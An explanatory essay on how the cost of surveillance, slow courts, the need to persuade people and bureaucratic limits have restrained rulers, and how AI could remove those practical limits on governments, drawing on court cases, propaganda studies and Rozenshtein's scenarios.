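| Method | Cost per hour over 1 day | Cost per hour over 28 days | Total for 28 days |
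|---|---|---|---|
| Five cars following covertly | $275 | $275 | $184,800 |
| One car following a beeper | $113 | $105 | $70,760 |
| One car with a device that imitates a phone mast | $105 | $105 | $70,560 |
| GPS device attached to the car | $10 | $0.36 | $240 |
| Location data from a phone company | $1.25 to $5.21 | $0.04 to $4.17 | $30 to $2,800 |

Police could track 770 people by GPS, or 6,160 people through the cheapest phone company, for the price of following one suspect with five cars for four weeks. Before GPS, nobody needed a law against following thousands of innocent people, because no police force could afford to. The beeper made tracking cheaper, but police still had to pay two agents for every hour they followed someone, a cost that GPS nearly eliminated.

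Police use of GPS tracking was already routine when the Supreme Court ruled on it in *United States v. Jones* (2012). In a survey published that year by the Police Executive Research Forum, 83 percent of more than seventy law enforcement agencies used it. All nine justices agreed that the tracking of Antoine Jones was a search. But the majority opinion rested on agents having physically attached a device to his car, which left unclear what tracking the police could do without touching a car.

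The ruling brought back some of the old cost of tracking people. Bankston and Soltani cite a report that the FBI often replaced GPS devices with teams of six to eight agents afterwards, which would cost $300 to $400 an hour at the rates they use. But in Jones's own case, prosecutors turned to his mobile phone's location records, and he eventually pleaded guilty.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that investigators of a series of armed robberies should have had a warrant to obtain 127 days of Timothy Carpenter's phone location data. The data contained 12,898 location points, about a hundred a day. Chief Justice John Roberts observed that this kind of tracking was remarkably cheap and easy compared with older methods. Phone companies had been selling such data to the police since at least 2009. An appeal court later upheld Carpenter's convictions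 anyway, ruling that the investigators had relied in good faith on the law as it stood.

| Year | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1928 | *Olmstead* | Police may tap a line without a warrant if they do not trespass |
| 1934 | Communications Act | Nobody may intercept and divulge a call without permission |
| 1967 | *Katz* | Secretly recording a private call is a search |
| 1968 | Federal wiretap statute | Police need a judge's order to tap a telephone |
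| 1983 | *Knotts* | Police may follow a beeper on public roads without a warrant |
| 2012 | *Jones* | Attaching a GPS device to a car to track it is a search |
| 2018 | *Carpenter* | Police generally need a warrant for a week or more of phone location records |

Bankston and Soltani proposed a rule that might have led to quicker decisions. Under it, courts would treat a new method of surveillance as a search if it cost no more than a tenth as much as the method it replaced. The rule explains why the Supreme Court treated beepers and GPS differently. Using a beeper cost about 40 percent as much as following a suspect with five cars, while GPS tracking over 28 days cost less than half a percent as much as using a beeper. Bankston and Soltani admit that the tenfold threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

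A more serious weakness is that the rule compares each method only with the previous generation of technology. If each new device cost a third as much as the last, none would cross the threshold, but the fifth would make surveillance 243 times cheaper than it was at the start. A police force could escape the rule by moving in small steps, as elected leaders do when they erode a democracy gradually.

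### Do courts restore the balance?

The law eventually restricted both wiretapping and location tracking, and some legal scholars see this as part of a general pattern. Kerr (2011) argues in *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment* that when technology or social practice changes how much power the police have, courts adjust the rules to restore the earlier balance. They tighten the rules when new tools help the police and loosen them when new tools help criminals. In 1925, for example, the Supreme Court allowed police to search cars without a warrant if they had good reason to suspect a crime, because a driver could leave before a judge could issue one.

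Two later decisions strengthened Kerr's case. Police had long been free to search the pockets of someone they arrested, but in *Riley v. California* (2014) the Supreme Court required a warrant to search the person's phone, which contains far more private information than anyone used to carry in a pocket. According to Stanford Law School's *A Path Forward for the Fourth Amendment*, Kerr regards *Riley* and *Carpenter* as proof that the Court has adopted his theory as its method.

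The theory does not fit every case. Slobogin (2011), in *An Original Take on Originalism*, points to *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), which required police to get a warrant before scanning a house with a heat-sensing camera. The Court also suggested that police may look into a home without a warrant using technology that is "in general public use". If courts followed that suggestion, people would lose protection as a device became popular, and nothing would restore the earlier balance. The longer a court took to rule, the more likely the device would already be common.

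Even where the theory fits, people may be exposed for decades before courts restore the balance. Kerr defends judicial delay as an important precondition for getting the adjustment right, since judges who rule while a technology is still changing may misunderstand it. Courts therefore face Collingridge's dilemma. But the decision in *Katz* came too late to help people whose calls the FBI had tapped in the 1940s. Courts also have to wait for somebody to bring a case, which people can't do if they don't know the government is watching them.

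Some years of uncertainty may be worth tolerating in ordinary policing to get a better rule. That uncertainty is much harder to justify when someone is trying to seize power. A court that needs 39 years to correct its mistake offers no protection against someone who moves as fast as Hitler did. The American courts also remained independent throughout the wiretapping dispute. A ruler who used surveillance to intimidate or replace judges could prevent the courts from ever restoring the balance.

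### AI and Congress in late 2026

Telephone tapping changed fairly little while Congress argued about it, so a bill drafted in 1930 would still have made sense in 1960. AI is changing much faster. The most detailed outside estimate of one company's pace is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave it access to internal data and staff for about 11 weeks.

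METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It guessed, with great uncertainty, that about 80 percent of the acceleration came from using AI to develop AI. Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR considered this very weak evidence.

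The estimate could also be too high because progress may be slower on messier work than on well-specified tasks, which a computer can grade. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period. Outsiders can do little to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that policymakers find it hard to judge the pace because most of the research happens inside the companies. Collingridge thought that early in a technology's life nobody had the information regulators needed, but in this case a company has some of it and a commercial reason to keep it private.

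Congress had passed no major law on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, by 4 December 2026. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that none of the 11 AI bills approved in committee over the summer had reached the floor of the House of Representatives. By December, AP found several more bills and drafts but no clear consensus on their main ideas, or on whether federal rules should override state ones. Senator Chris Van Hollen compared the Senate's pace to a glacier's, according to Omni's *Förnyad vilja att enas om AI-reglering i USA*. The November elections gave the Democrats, who had promised to regulate AI, majorities in both houses from January. But Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe a new source of delay, which is that some incoming committee leaders oppose a special panel on AI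 because they want to protect their own committees' authority.

In the meantime, President Donald Trump and the heads of the leading AI developers signed an accord in September that relied mainly on voluntary measures, such as internal and external audits. Scheuerman's theory predicts that the executive will act where the legislature has not, though here the president used the opportunity to encourage companies to police themselves.

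Several states have already passed AI laws, so AI companies face some legal limits even without a federal law. Most organisations still need time to learn how to use new models, so faster improvement in models doesn't translate directly into more power. AI companies are an exception because they can use a new model before anyone else can buy it, and METR's estimate suggests that Anthropic has already gained a good deal from doing so.

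The faster pace matters most for laws that depend on what models can do. If such a law takes two years to get from draft to enforcement, a company improving at twice its earlier rate will make four years' worth of progress by the old standard in that time. A definition of a dangerous model could be out of date before anyone has to comply with it. Laws that restrict conduct tend to last longer. The 1968 statute still governs wiretapping because it regulates listening to other people's conversations, whatever equipment the listener uses. Even so, Congress had to extend it to email and other electronic messages in 1986.

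## Does the need to persuade people restrain rulers?

A law restrains a ruler only if people are willing to enforce it, and a ruler who ignores the law still needs people to carry out orders. Some political thinkers have concluded that even a tyrant governs by persuasion. If they are right, every ruler has to win over people who could refuse.

In *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude*, which he wrote as a student in about 1552, the French writer Étienne de la Boétie asked why a million people would serve one man who was often weaker than any of them. A tyrant has only two eyes and two hands, he argued, so he relies on his subjects to spy on and beat one another. La Boétie concluded that they could bring him down without attacking him if they stopped serving him.

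Nearly two centuries later, the philosopher David Hume argued in *Of the First Principles of Government* that since the governed always have force on their side, their governors have "nothing to support them but opinion". He applied this to even the harshest military governments. A Roman emperor might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, he wrote, but had to lead his guards "like men, by their opinion".

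The reasoning is that a ruler is no stronger than anyone else and depends on other people to do almost everything. Together, those people are stronger than the ruler, so something in their minds must make them obey, and the ruler loses power if they change their minds. The weak point is the assumption that they can act together, since a thousand people who each expect the others to stay at home are weaker than ten soldiers.

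Hume's term "opinion" included people's sense that a government has a right to rule, and their view that it is about as good as any other that could easily replace it. Someone who thinks the king is a liar may therefore still obey because the alternative looks no better.

La Boétie himself described a way to rule without convincing most people. Five or six favourites share the tyrant's plunder, six hundred people profit under them, and six thousand more profit under the six hundred by governing provinces or handling money. These roughly 6,600 people are two-thirds of one percent of the million he imagined. He thought they tied many more people to the tyrant, through profit rather than admiration. The arrangement endangers the tyrant because his favourites know how little he can be trusted, and la Boétie noted that the killers of tyrants were often their own favourites.

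### Belief, support, fear and expectation

A ruler can get obedience in at least four ways, and only some of them involve persuading anyone that the ruler is right.

| What the ruler relies on | Why a person obeys | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | They think the ruler's claims are true | Evidence from a source they trust |
| Willing support | They share the ruler's aims or profit from the regime | Losing the benefit, or a better offer |
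| Compliance from fear | They expect punishment | Police or soldiers who refuse to punish |
| Expectation that others will comply | They think that resisting would leave them alone | A public sign that others will resist |

People fear a ruler largely because they expect others to obey him. Hume pointed out that nobody would fear a tyrant who ruled by fear alone, because one man's bodily force does not reach far. The rest of his power must come from our own opinion or from "the presumed opinion of others". A shopkeeper obeys because he expects the policeman to obey, and the policeman may obey because he expects his colleagues to, so all of them could be obeying a ruler they privately want gone.

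### Opposition that nobody can see

In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) turned this idea into a model. Each person has a private preference, which they would express in a secret ballot, and a public one, which they show others. Openly siding with the larger camp brings rewards and company and avoids punishment. Hiding one's real view is psychologically uncomfortable, especially for people who feel strongly. Since one person hardly affects the outcome, each weighs only these personal gains and losses. People who dislike the government therefore join the opposition openly once it looks big enough, and those who dislike it most join first.

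Suppose a country has ten people. One will protest alone. The other nine will join only if they see at least 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 people, respectively, already protesting. The first person goes out, nobody follows, and the government appears to have 90 percent support. Then a rise in the price of bread makes one of the two people who were waiting for two protesters willing to join a single protester. The second protester brings out a third, then a fourth, until all ten are in the street, even though the price rise changed only one person's willingness to protest.

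Kuran used the model to explain why revolutions surprise even the people who lead them. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study judged his position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. As late as December, Khomeini's aides were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa expired the following April.

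The theory is hard to test, because nobody can measure private preferences while people are hiding them. It also predicts that revolutions will be hard to predict, so few events could prove it wrong. But the logic is sound, and it shows that a ruler may only need to keep the opposition looking small. The silence that protects the ruler also hides how much real support the ruler has. Kuran suggests that revolutionary governments often repress and indoctrinate even people who fought for them because of this uncertainty, and because their leaders remember how quickly support for the last government disappeared.

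### Propaganda that people don't believe

If expectations matter more than beliefs, propaganda can help a ruler even when it convinces nobody. The political scientist Haifeng Huang (2015) argues that propaganda on the scale of China's is expensive, so producing it is credible evidence of a government's resources and capacity. He found that Chinese college students with more exposure to political education were no more satisfied with the system of government, but they were more likely to think the state was good at keeping control and less willing to take part in dissent.

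Students with more exposure may have differed in other ways, so Huang ran an experiment, reported in *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda* (2018). In April 2016, he recruited 598 people through a Chinese crowd-working website. Some read a gushing poem about General Secretary Xi Jinping by an editor at the state news agency. Others read a furious editorial against Ren Zhiqiang, a property tycoon who had criticised the government, and others read a report that 95 percent of overseas viewers had enjoyed a widely mocked television gala. A control group read no propaganda. Huang then asked participants what they thought of the country and government, and whether they would join a "collective walk", a well-understood code for a protest.

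The propaganda worsened people's opinions by about 0.19 on an index five points wide and reduced their willingness to protest by about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The report about the gala had no clear effect on opinions but reduced willingness to protest almost as much as the other two texts did. That is what one would expect if the report worked by displaying power.

These effects are small, and people who say they would join a protest may not join one. The texts might also have made participants more nervous about answering honestly, but then they would presumably have praised the government more, and they criticised it more. A later study, *Propaganda, Presumed Influence, and Collective Protest* (Huang and Cruz, 2022), found signs that propaganda can control dissent more effectively through people's perceptions of others than by influencing them directly. This is close to what Hume meant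 by presumed opinion.

Huang thinks heavy-handed propaganda helps a government in the short run but harms it later, because it uses up goodwill the government may need if it becomes less able to keep control. A ruler who relies on such propaganda doesn't need people to believe it, but depends more on continuing to look strong.

### German radio under two governments

Rulers may still want people to believe them. German radio offers unusually good evidence of whether they can achieve this, because its political slant changed twice within four years. Until 1929, the stations broadcast concerts, lectures and weather reports but almost no politics. The Weimar government then began using them to defend itself, and almost completely excluded the Nazis. After Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, the Nazis took control. Nazi officials had spoken on the radio four times in the previous ten years.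 They spoke 28 times in the five weeks before the election of March 1933, and Hitler gave 16 of those speeches.

Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, calculated radio signal strength in 958 districts from the terrain and the location and power of the transmitters. They then compared how the Nazi vote changed in places with better and worse reception.

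While the Weimar government controlled the radio, the Nazis gained less where reception was good. Adena and colleagues estimate that without radio the Nazis would have won 22.3 percent of the vote in September 1930 instead of 18.2 percent. By the election of March 1933 the Nazis had controlled the radio for five weeks, and it increased their vote. They won 43.9 percent, compared with an estimated total of about 41.0 percent without radio. The difference is roughly a quarter of what they had gained since November 1932.

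Even in 1934, only about a third of German households had a radio. If people without one were unaffected, a shift of 2.9 percentage points in the overall vote means that radio moved the vote of listeners by about 9 points. If the Nazis and their allies had lost 2.9 points to their opponents, they would have lost their narrow majority in the Reichstag, though this might not have changed much, given the arrests of Communist members.

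The method assumes that places with good reception did not change for some other reason at the same moments. Before the stations broadcast politics, radio had no effect on political outcomes, which supports this assumption. The estimate for 1933 is less secure, since the Nazis were also attacking their opponents' meetings and closing opposition newspapers. If they did this more around the cities, where reception was better, terror could account for some of the apparent effect of radio.

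Adena and colleagues also found that once Hitler was secure in power, Germans wrote more anti-Semitic letters to the newspaper *Der Stürmer* from places where people could hear Nazi radio. The Nazis also deported more Jews from these places before 1942, mostly after ordinary Germans had denounced them. The effect was strongest in towns where people had attacked Jews during the Black Death of 1348 to 1350, or had voted for extreme nationalists in 1924. In towns with a Jewish community and little history of anti-Semitism, the broadcasts reduced both letters and deportations.

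Adena and colleagues conclude from this backfire that at least part of the broadcasts' effect was real persuasion, for or against the regime. If the broadcasts had worked only by telling people who already hated Jews that nobody would punish them, they should have had little or no effect in tolerant towns, but people there seem to have moved away from the message.

### Speeches and newspapers

Selb and Munzert (2018), in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, found that Hitler's speeches had a negligible effect on the vote, though his reputation as an orator suggests that they should have mattered even more than radio. The exception was the presidential runoff in April 1932, which followed an unusually short, intense and one-sided campaign. The study used extensive data on his public speeches from 1927 to 1933 and covered five national elections. It compared changes in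 the vote over time, because Hitler chose where to speak, often to win votes, and simply comparing towns he visited with towns he didn't would be misleading.

This kind of comparison can miss an effect that spreads nationwide, for instance through newspaper reports of a speech. Still, if seeing Hitler in person had changed many minds, the effect should have been visible in the places he visited. A rally probably attracted mainly people who already liked him, while radio at home also reached people who would never have gone to one.

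Hitler's opponents were no more successful in print. Liberal publishers such as Ullstein and Mosse had millions of readers and attacked him vigorously. The Nazi press had far fewer readers and was badly produced, yet the party's share of the vote rose from 2.6 percent in 1928 to 18.3 percent in 1930. Hermann Ullstein later guessed that half of his family's readers had secretly supported Hitler. Hung's *To Constantly Swim against the Tide Is Suicide* treats this as a prime example of how limited the influence of mass media can be.

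The newspapers may have had some effect, since nobody knows how those readers would have voted if the papers had supported Hitler. But newspaper readers, unlike radio listeners, could easily choose something else, and the need to retain an audience restrained the people who were trying to warn against Hitler. In October 1929, an Ullstein branch manager in Berlin reported that many long-standing subscribers to the *Vossische Zeitung* had cancelled because it had become too partisan. In December 1931, with advertising shrinking in the Depression, Ullstein's management told senior editors to make their political coverage less aggressive. Six days later, one of the company's papers revealed a secret Nazi plan for a private air force, and the company soon removed the editor.

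### What children learned at school

The Nazis had more time and less competition with children. Schools taught racial ideology throughout the curriculum, and children had to join the Hitler Youth, whose training handbook devoted 45 of its 105 pages to race. In *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, Voigtländer and Voth (2015) looked for lasting effects in surveys from 1996 and 2006 of about 5,300 people of German descent in 264 towns and cities.

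Someone counted as a committed anti-Semite only if they gave one of the two most hostile answers, on a seven-point scale, to each of three questions. One question was whether Jews were partly responsible for their own persecution. Among people born outside the 1930s, 3.6 percent met this standard. More than half a century after the Nazis fell, the share was 5.8 percentage points higher among those born in the 1930s, after allowing for education and other differences. Even so, about nine in ten people in that generation were not committed anti-Semites by this measure.

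The message again worked best where people were already sympathetic. The increase was larger in places that had voted for anti-Semitic parties between 1890 and 1912. The numbers of radio subscribers, cinema seats and Nazi party members in a town did not predict the increase, so Voigtländer and Voth think schools and youth organisations were probably responsible.

They reached that conclusion by elimination, because every child went to school and there was no untaught group to compare. Those who grew up in the 1930s also lived through bombing, defeat and occupation as children, which could have shaped their attitudes. The results are less consistent for people born in the 1920s, who were more hostile to Jews on average, although the men were not unusually likely to be committed anti-Semites. Voigtländer and Voth argue that many of the most fanatical men had volunteered for army divisions with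 very high casualties, and show that fewer men of that age survived in the more anti-Semitic towns.

### How much did hate radio contribute to the Rwandan genocide?

Between April and July 1994, Hutu extremists in Rwanda's government, their militias and large numbers of civilians killed at least 500,000 people from the Tutsi minority. Throughout the killings, a popular radio station, Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), called for the extermination of the Tutsi. The International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda later convicted its founders.

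In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) estimated how much of the violence the station caused. Rwanda is so hilly that one village could have good reception while a neighbouring one had none, more or less by chance. He compared each village's reception with the number of people local courts later prosecuted there. In total, the courts prosecuted about 77,000 people for organised violence, mostly in militias, and 432,000 for violence as individuals. A one standard deviation increase in reception went with 12 to 13 percent more participation in the violence. Reception of another station, which did not call for genocide, had no such effect.

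Across the country, the broadcasts account for about 51,000 participants, or 10 percent of the total. Some 22,000 of them took part in organised violence, 16,000 of them because neighbouring villages had reception. This suggests that militias who heard the broadcasts recruited people nearby. The other 29,000 or so acted individually, and they make up 7 percent of everyone prosecuted for individual violence. The station thus seems to have influenced organised killers much more than ordinary civilians.

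The main objection is that reception may be a poor measure of who listened. Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, notes that 34 percent of Rwandan households owned a radio in 1991, although by Yanagizawa-Drott's figures only about 20 percent of the population had reception. People in similar countries took radios to the fields, and many Rwandan fields were on slopes where reception was better. Rwandans also listened at neighbours' houses and passed on what they heard. One militia member spent his mornings listening to the radio on the roof of his shop, then came down and told people the news.

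If these errors were random, they would probably make the station's influence look smaller than it was. But they may not have been random, because the terrain affected both the signal and where people chose to live. Danning also cites a study that used the same data for larger districts and found no significant link with the amount of killing.

Interviews with the killers point mostly to other causes. The political scientist Scott Straus spoke to 210 of them, and most said that local people had mobilised them face to face. He also found that the most extreme broadcasts came after most of the killing was over. Danning accepts that these findings are compatible with a modest role for radio, since radio's estimated share of 10 percent leaves 90 percent to other causes.

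The estimate also doesn't show how many people the station convinced, because it doesn't separate listeners' motives. RTLM spread hatred, but it also made clear that the government wanted Hutus to kill and would not punish them. A listener could have joined in the killing out of belief, greed for a neighbour's property or fear of seeming disloyal.

### When does mass persuasion work?

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier has argued that mass persuasion mostly fails, because people judge what they hear by whether it fits their existing beliefs and whether they trust the source. Danning cites a 2017 article by Mercier for the conclusion that propaganda is much less effective than policymakers and some scholars have assumed, and adds that it often persuades only people who were already inclined to agree.

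Much of the evidence suggests that people are hard to persuade. Hitler's speeches won few votes, liberal newspapers could not hold their own readers, and anti-Semitic broadcasts backfired in tolerant towns. Danning also describes a study that found no link between West German television and protests in East Germany. But another study found that people in Croatian villages that could pick up Serbian radio became more likely to vote for extreme nationalist parties.

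The German election results and the schools are harder cases for Mercier. Adena and colleagues found that radio moved votes in both directions within a few years, which is difficult to explain by fixed sympathies alone. One difference from the newspapers is that a single side controlled radio, and listeners had few other stations. The 1932 runoff, the only election in which Hitler's speeches clearly helped him, was also unusually one-sided. Children had even less to compare their lessons with, and fewer settled beliefs to check them against.

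The findings are therefore fairly consistent. Persuasion worked best when the persuader had a monopoly of the medium, a young audience or already sympathetic listeners, and the effects were largest when more than one of these conditions held. This pattern rests on a few cases, most of them German, and other researchers might have classified them differently.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as failure. Radio did not change the votes of the great majority of Germans in March 1933, which Mercier could fairly call a failure of mass persuasion, but a politician who needed three more points would call it a success.

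Short experiments may also miss what propaganda does over many years. In *Framing Foreign Aid*, Shen and Shuyan Huang tested different ways of presenting China's foreign aid to Chinese respondents and found no average effect. Support for aid was already high, and they suggest that years of state messages had persuaded people before the experiment began. That is plausible, but people who had always ignored such messages would also have shown no effect.

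### How much does this restrain a ruler?

The need to persuade most people is a weak restraint on rulers, who can often govern without doing so. They can pay some people, frighten others and keep the rest from discovering how many people share their views. When persuasion would help, rulers often need only win over a small share of voters in a close election or encourage people who are already sympathetic.

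Rulers who want more than obedience have a harder task. A government that wants its subjects to inform on their neighbours needs some of them to be willing, which is what la Boétie meant by borrowing their eyes. Nazi radio persuaded fewer people to denounce Jews in towns with little history of anti-Semitism, so opinion there limited the regime for a time. But this did not protect the victims for long, because from the autumn of 1941 the German state deported Jews systematically and no longer needed their neighbours to denounce them.

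Changing what a whole population believes also takes time. Judging by the German surveys, schools can do it, but a ruler has to wait for the pupils to grow up. Someone trying to seize power in weeks has to work with the opinions people already have. All of this evidence concerns media that gave everyone much the same message, unlike a chatbot, which can adapt its message to each person.

Refusal by soldiers, police and officials restrains rulers much more than public disbelief does, but Kuran's model applies to them too. They may all obey unwillingly until something like the vote in Seoul shows each of them that the others might refuse, so nobody can count on their refusal coming in time.

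Competition between persuaders protected Germans better than scepticism did, and the Weimar government weakened that protection while trying to defend itself. It kept the Nazis off the air, which reduced their vote in 1930. In the second half of 1932 it went further. It centralised the regional stations and put them under the Interior Ministry, which ordered them to set aside an hour a day for ministers' programmes. When Hitler became chancellor a few months later, he took over a broadcasting system that the state already controlled.

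## Could AI remove the practical limits on governments?

When officials don't do what their leaders want, it is usually because they never learned of it, misunderstood it or had no time, and rarely because they defied an order outright. These failures limit governments that hold office lawfully and act through existing laws and agencies. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, argues that practical limits have restrained American presidents more than the Constitution has, and that AI could remove those limits without any change in the law.

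Rozenshtein, a law professor, learned how hard the federal bureaucracy is to govern when he worked on national security at the Justice Department. No president can follow what nearly 3 million employees are doing. In 1952 Harry Truman predicted that his successor, General Dwight Eisenhower, would sit in the Oval Office saying "Do this! Do that!" and nothing would happen. AI can now do some of those employees' work, or help to check it. In the US military's Project Maven, which uses AI to analyse video, 20 people can do what used to take 2,000. In Mann's terms, AI could increase a president's infrastructural power without changing the formal limits on despotic power.

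Rozenshtein describes five ways AI could remove the practical limits on governments: permanent emergencies, complete enforcement of the law, dominance of public information, secret operations too fast to oversee, and an AI system that applies the president's preferences throughout the government.

### Emergencies, messages and secrets

American courts have usually deferred to presidents in emergencies, so the main limit on emergency powers was that wars and crises ended. Rozenshtein thinks AI-assisted attacks on power grids, banks and water systems could become frequent enough to justify a permanent emergency. A president might respond to one attack by having AI monitor all network traffic and screen financial transactions. The monitoring could continue even if the attack ended within 48 hours. That would be dangerous if, as Lührmann and Rooney's research suggests, emergency powers help erode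 democracy. But Rozenshtein also notes that more than 40 national emergencies were already in force in 2025, so American emergencies had stopped being temporary before AI played much of a role.

A president could also use AI to flood the public with messages. The First Amendment does not restrict the government's own speech, so the main limits on how much it says have been staff and time. Rozenshtein imagines a scandal in 2027 in which a worried parent in Ohio sees claims that a congressional investigation threatens police funding, while a law student next door reads that the investigation is a partisan witch hunt. Such messaging would work best if social media companies agreed to hide competing news. Without their help, the government's messages would compete with many others, and German radio was most persuasive when a single side controlled it.

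Congress already finds secret military operations hard to oversee, and AI adds systems that even their designers cannot fully explain. The legal scholar Ashley Deeks calls this combination a "double black box". In Rozenshtein's example, a foreign AI probes the controls of the East Coast's electricity grid at 3:47 in the morning. An American military system detects it within 30 milliseconds, chooses a counterattack in less than a second and disrupts foreign military networks within three minutes. An officer learns what has happened at 3:51. The president finds out at breakfast, and congressional leaders find out from CNN.

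In this story, speed weakens Congress's check on the president, but the president also loses power, having had no part in the decision.

### Enforcing every law

Governments have more laws than they can enforce. American prosecutors and agencies therefore have enforcement discretion, the freedom to choose which violations to pursue. The Supreme Court rarely lets anyone challenge a decision not to enforce a law, partly because it accepts that staff and money are scarce. AI could make that reason much weaker by reducing the staff and money that enforcement requires.

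Rozenshtein's main example is immigration. He imagines a president ordering the Department of Homeland Security to build a single system that finds everyone who has overstayed a visa and automatically starts a case against each of them. It could draw on facial recognition, financial records and social media. The president could say this was simply carrying out laws Congress had passed, and might even claim to be obliged to do it under the duty to see the laws faithfully executed that the majority cited in *Myers*.

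A hypothetical example shows how AI could make a law harsher without any change to its text. In a country where a million people have overstayed their visas, immigration officers have time for 20,000 cases a year and choose people who have committed serious crimes. All million are liable to deportation, but someone with a clean record is unlikely to face a case. If AI lets the same officers open 500,000 cases a year, that person has roughly an even chance of facing one within a year.

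Legislators may also have set heavy penalties because they expected the government to catch few people. A $5,000 fine costs offenders an average of $100 each if officials catch one in 50, but $5,000 if they catch everyone. Congress could restore the old average by cutting the fine to $100, but a president who liked the harsher system could veto the change. A president who wanted to enforce the law fully would no longer have to persuade Congress to pay for thousands more officers, and Congress would have to pass a law to prevent full enforcement.

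Even after the government finds people, somebody still has to arrest them, judge their cases and put them on a plane. If courts could hear only 50,000 cases a year, most of the 500,000 would have to wait. Complete enforcement is easier when a machine can handle the whole process, as with speeding fines or tax demands.

Australia automated welfare debt notices in a scheme known as Robodebt. Software spread a person's annual income evenly over the year and issued a debt notice if the result did not match the benefits they had received. Someone who earned $26,000 in six months and then lost their job appeared to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, including the fortnights when they were unemployed and entitled to help. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) describes how debts under the scheme were presumed correct and poor people had to disprove them. The government eventually conceded that the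 method was unlawful. It had been able to run the scheme without advanced AI by removing the officials who had checked individual cases.

Enforcement discretion isn't always merciful, though. In the early 1980s, hundreds of thousands of young American men failed to register for a possible military draft. The government prosecuted only a handful, all of whom had reported themselves or been reported by others, so the defendants were mostly open opponents of the draft. The Supreme Court upheld this policy in *Wayte v. United States* (1985). A system that treated every violator alike would not have singled out protesters. Rozenshtein accepts that automated enforcement could be more consistent and accurate than the decisions of millions of fallible officials.

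Even if AI makes laws easier to enforce, a government can still enforce them unequally. O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, points out that a government could use AI to search for crimes by its political opponents while ignoring its allies. The defendants might all be guilty, and courts seldom accept the argument that a prosecution is selective. A shortage of investigators used to limit how many opponents a government could treat this way.

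### A presidential oracle

The most ambitious of Rozenshtein's five mechanisms is an AI system, trained on a president's speeches, orders and social media posts, that officials would have to consult before acting. He estimates that even the most diligent president can pay attention to perhaps 30 big issues, but this system could supply a presidential opinion on matters as small as a wetlands permit or an organic food label. Staff would occasionally show the president a sample of its decisions and correct the system.

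The US government has already taken some early steps in this direction. In 2025 Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) asked federal employees to list their weekly accomplishments. Rozenshtein says that DOGE used AI to assess whether their work was essential, though he later acknowledged that he didn't know how far this effort had got. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Farrell and Shalizi report that the Pentagon's head of research wants employees to use AI agents to check proposed actions against the national defence strategy. They also quote Dean Ball, the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI plan, who wrote in 2025 that by the end of Trump's term, a president's complete control of the executive branch "may be more possible than anyone ever imagined".

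In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a conversation with Rozenshtein, the law professor Jack Goldsmith doubted that a model could learn what a president wants. He raised the American attack on a boat near Venezuela in September 2025, in which the commander ordered a second strike that Trump later said he would not have wanted. Goldsmith asked whether an AI trained on Trump's statements would have known that. Rozenshtein conceded that Trump's preferences are unstable and that AI would help least with such prominent decisions. He retreated to a weaker claim, that even a 10 percent increase in a president's power would matter a great deal. Goldsmith found this much easier to accept.

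However, an oracle could give somebody control even if it predicted the president inaccurately. If officials needed its approval to act, whoever ran it could stop them. Goldsmith's other question, about deliberation, is harder to answer. Officials who argue with one another sometimes discover facts that the president did not know, and a model of what the president already thinks would not include those facts.

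DiNapoli (2026), in *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, thinks AI would increase a president's power more by sending information up to the president than by sending preferences down. He proposes a single system in the Oval Office, with separate AI agents for subjects such as defence and the treasury, each drawing on its own classified and public data. This would reduce the president's ignorance, the same limit that once led kings to consult councils about the harvest. A president who could learn from a machine what an agency knows would have less need to stay on good terms with its experts.

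### How much do governments already use AI?

The US government publishes an inventory of its AI uses, in which 56 agencies reported 3,611 uses for 2025. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives a total of 1,757 for 2024, which would mean a rise of 105 percent. But CDO Magazine's *Federal Agencies Report 3600+ AI Use Cases as Adoption Accelerates* (2026) gives 2,133 for 2024, which would mean a rise of 69 percent.

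The total doesn't reflect how much each project matters. About half, 1,818, were in use or on trial in April 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* (2026). Agencies classified 445 as "high-impact", meaning that they can shape a decision with legal or other serious consequences. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals and pays benefits, had 215 of these, the Justice Department had 114 and Homeland Security had 55.

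The inventory is least informative about the agencies with the greatest power to spy or use force. The White House budget office (OMB)'s *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) tells agencies to certify their use of common commercial AI products but exempts the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. The figures show that AI is spreading quickly through the government, but they don't show that it has given the president more control.

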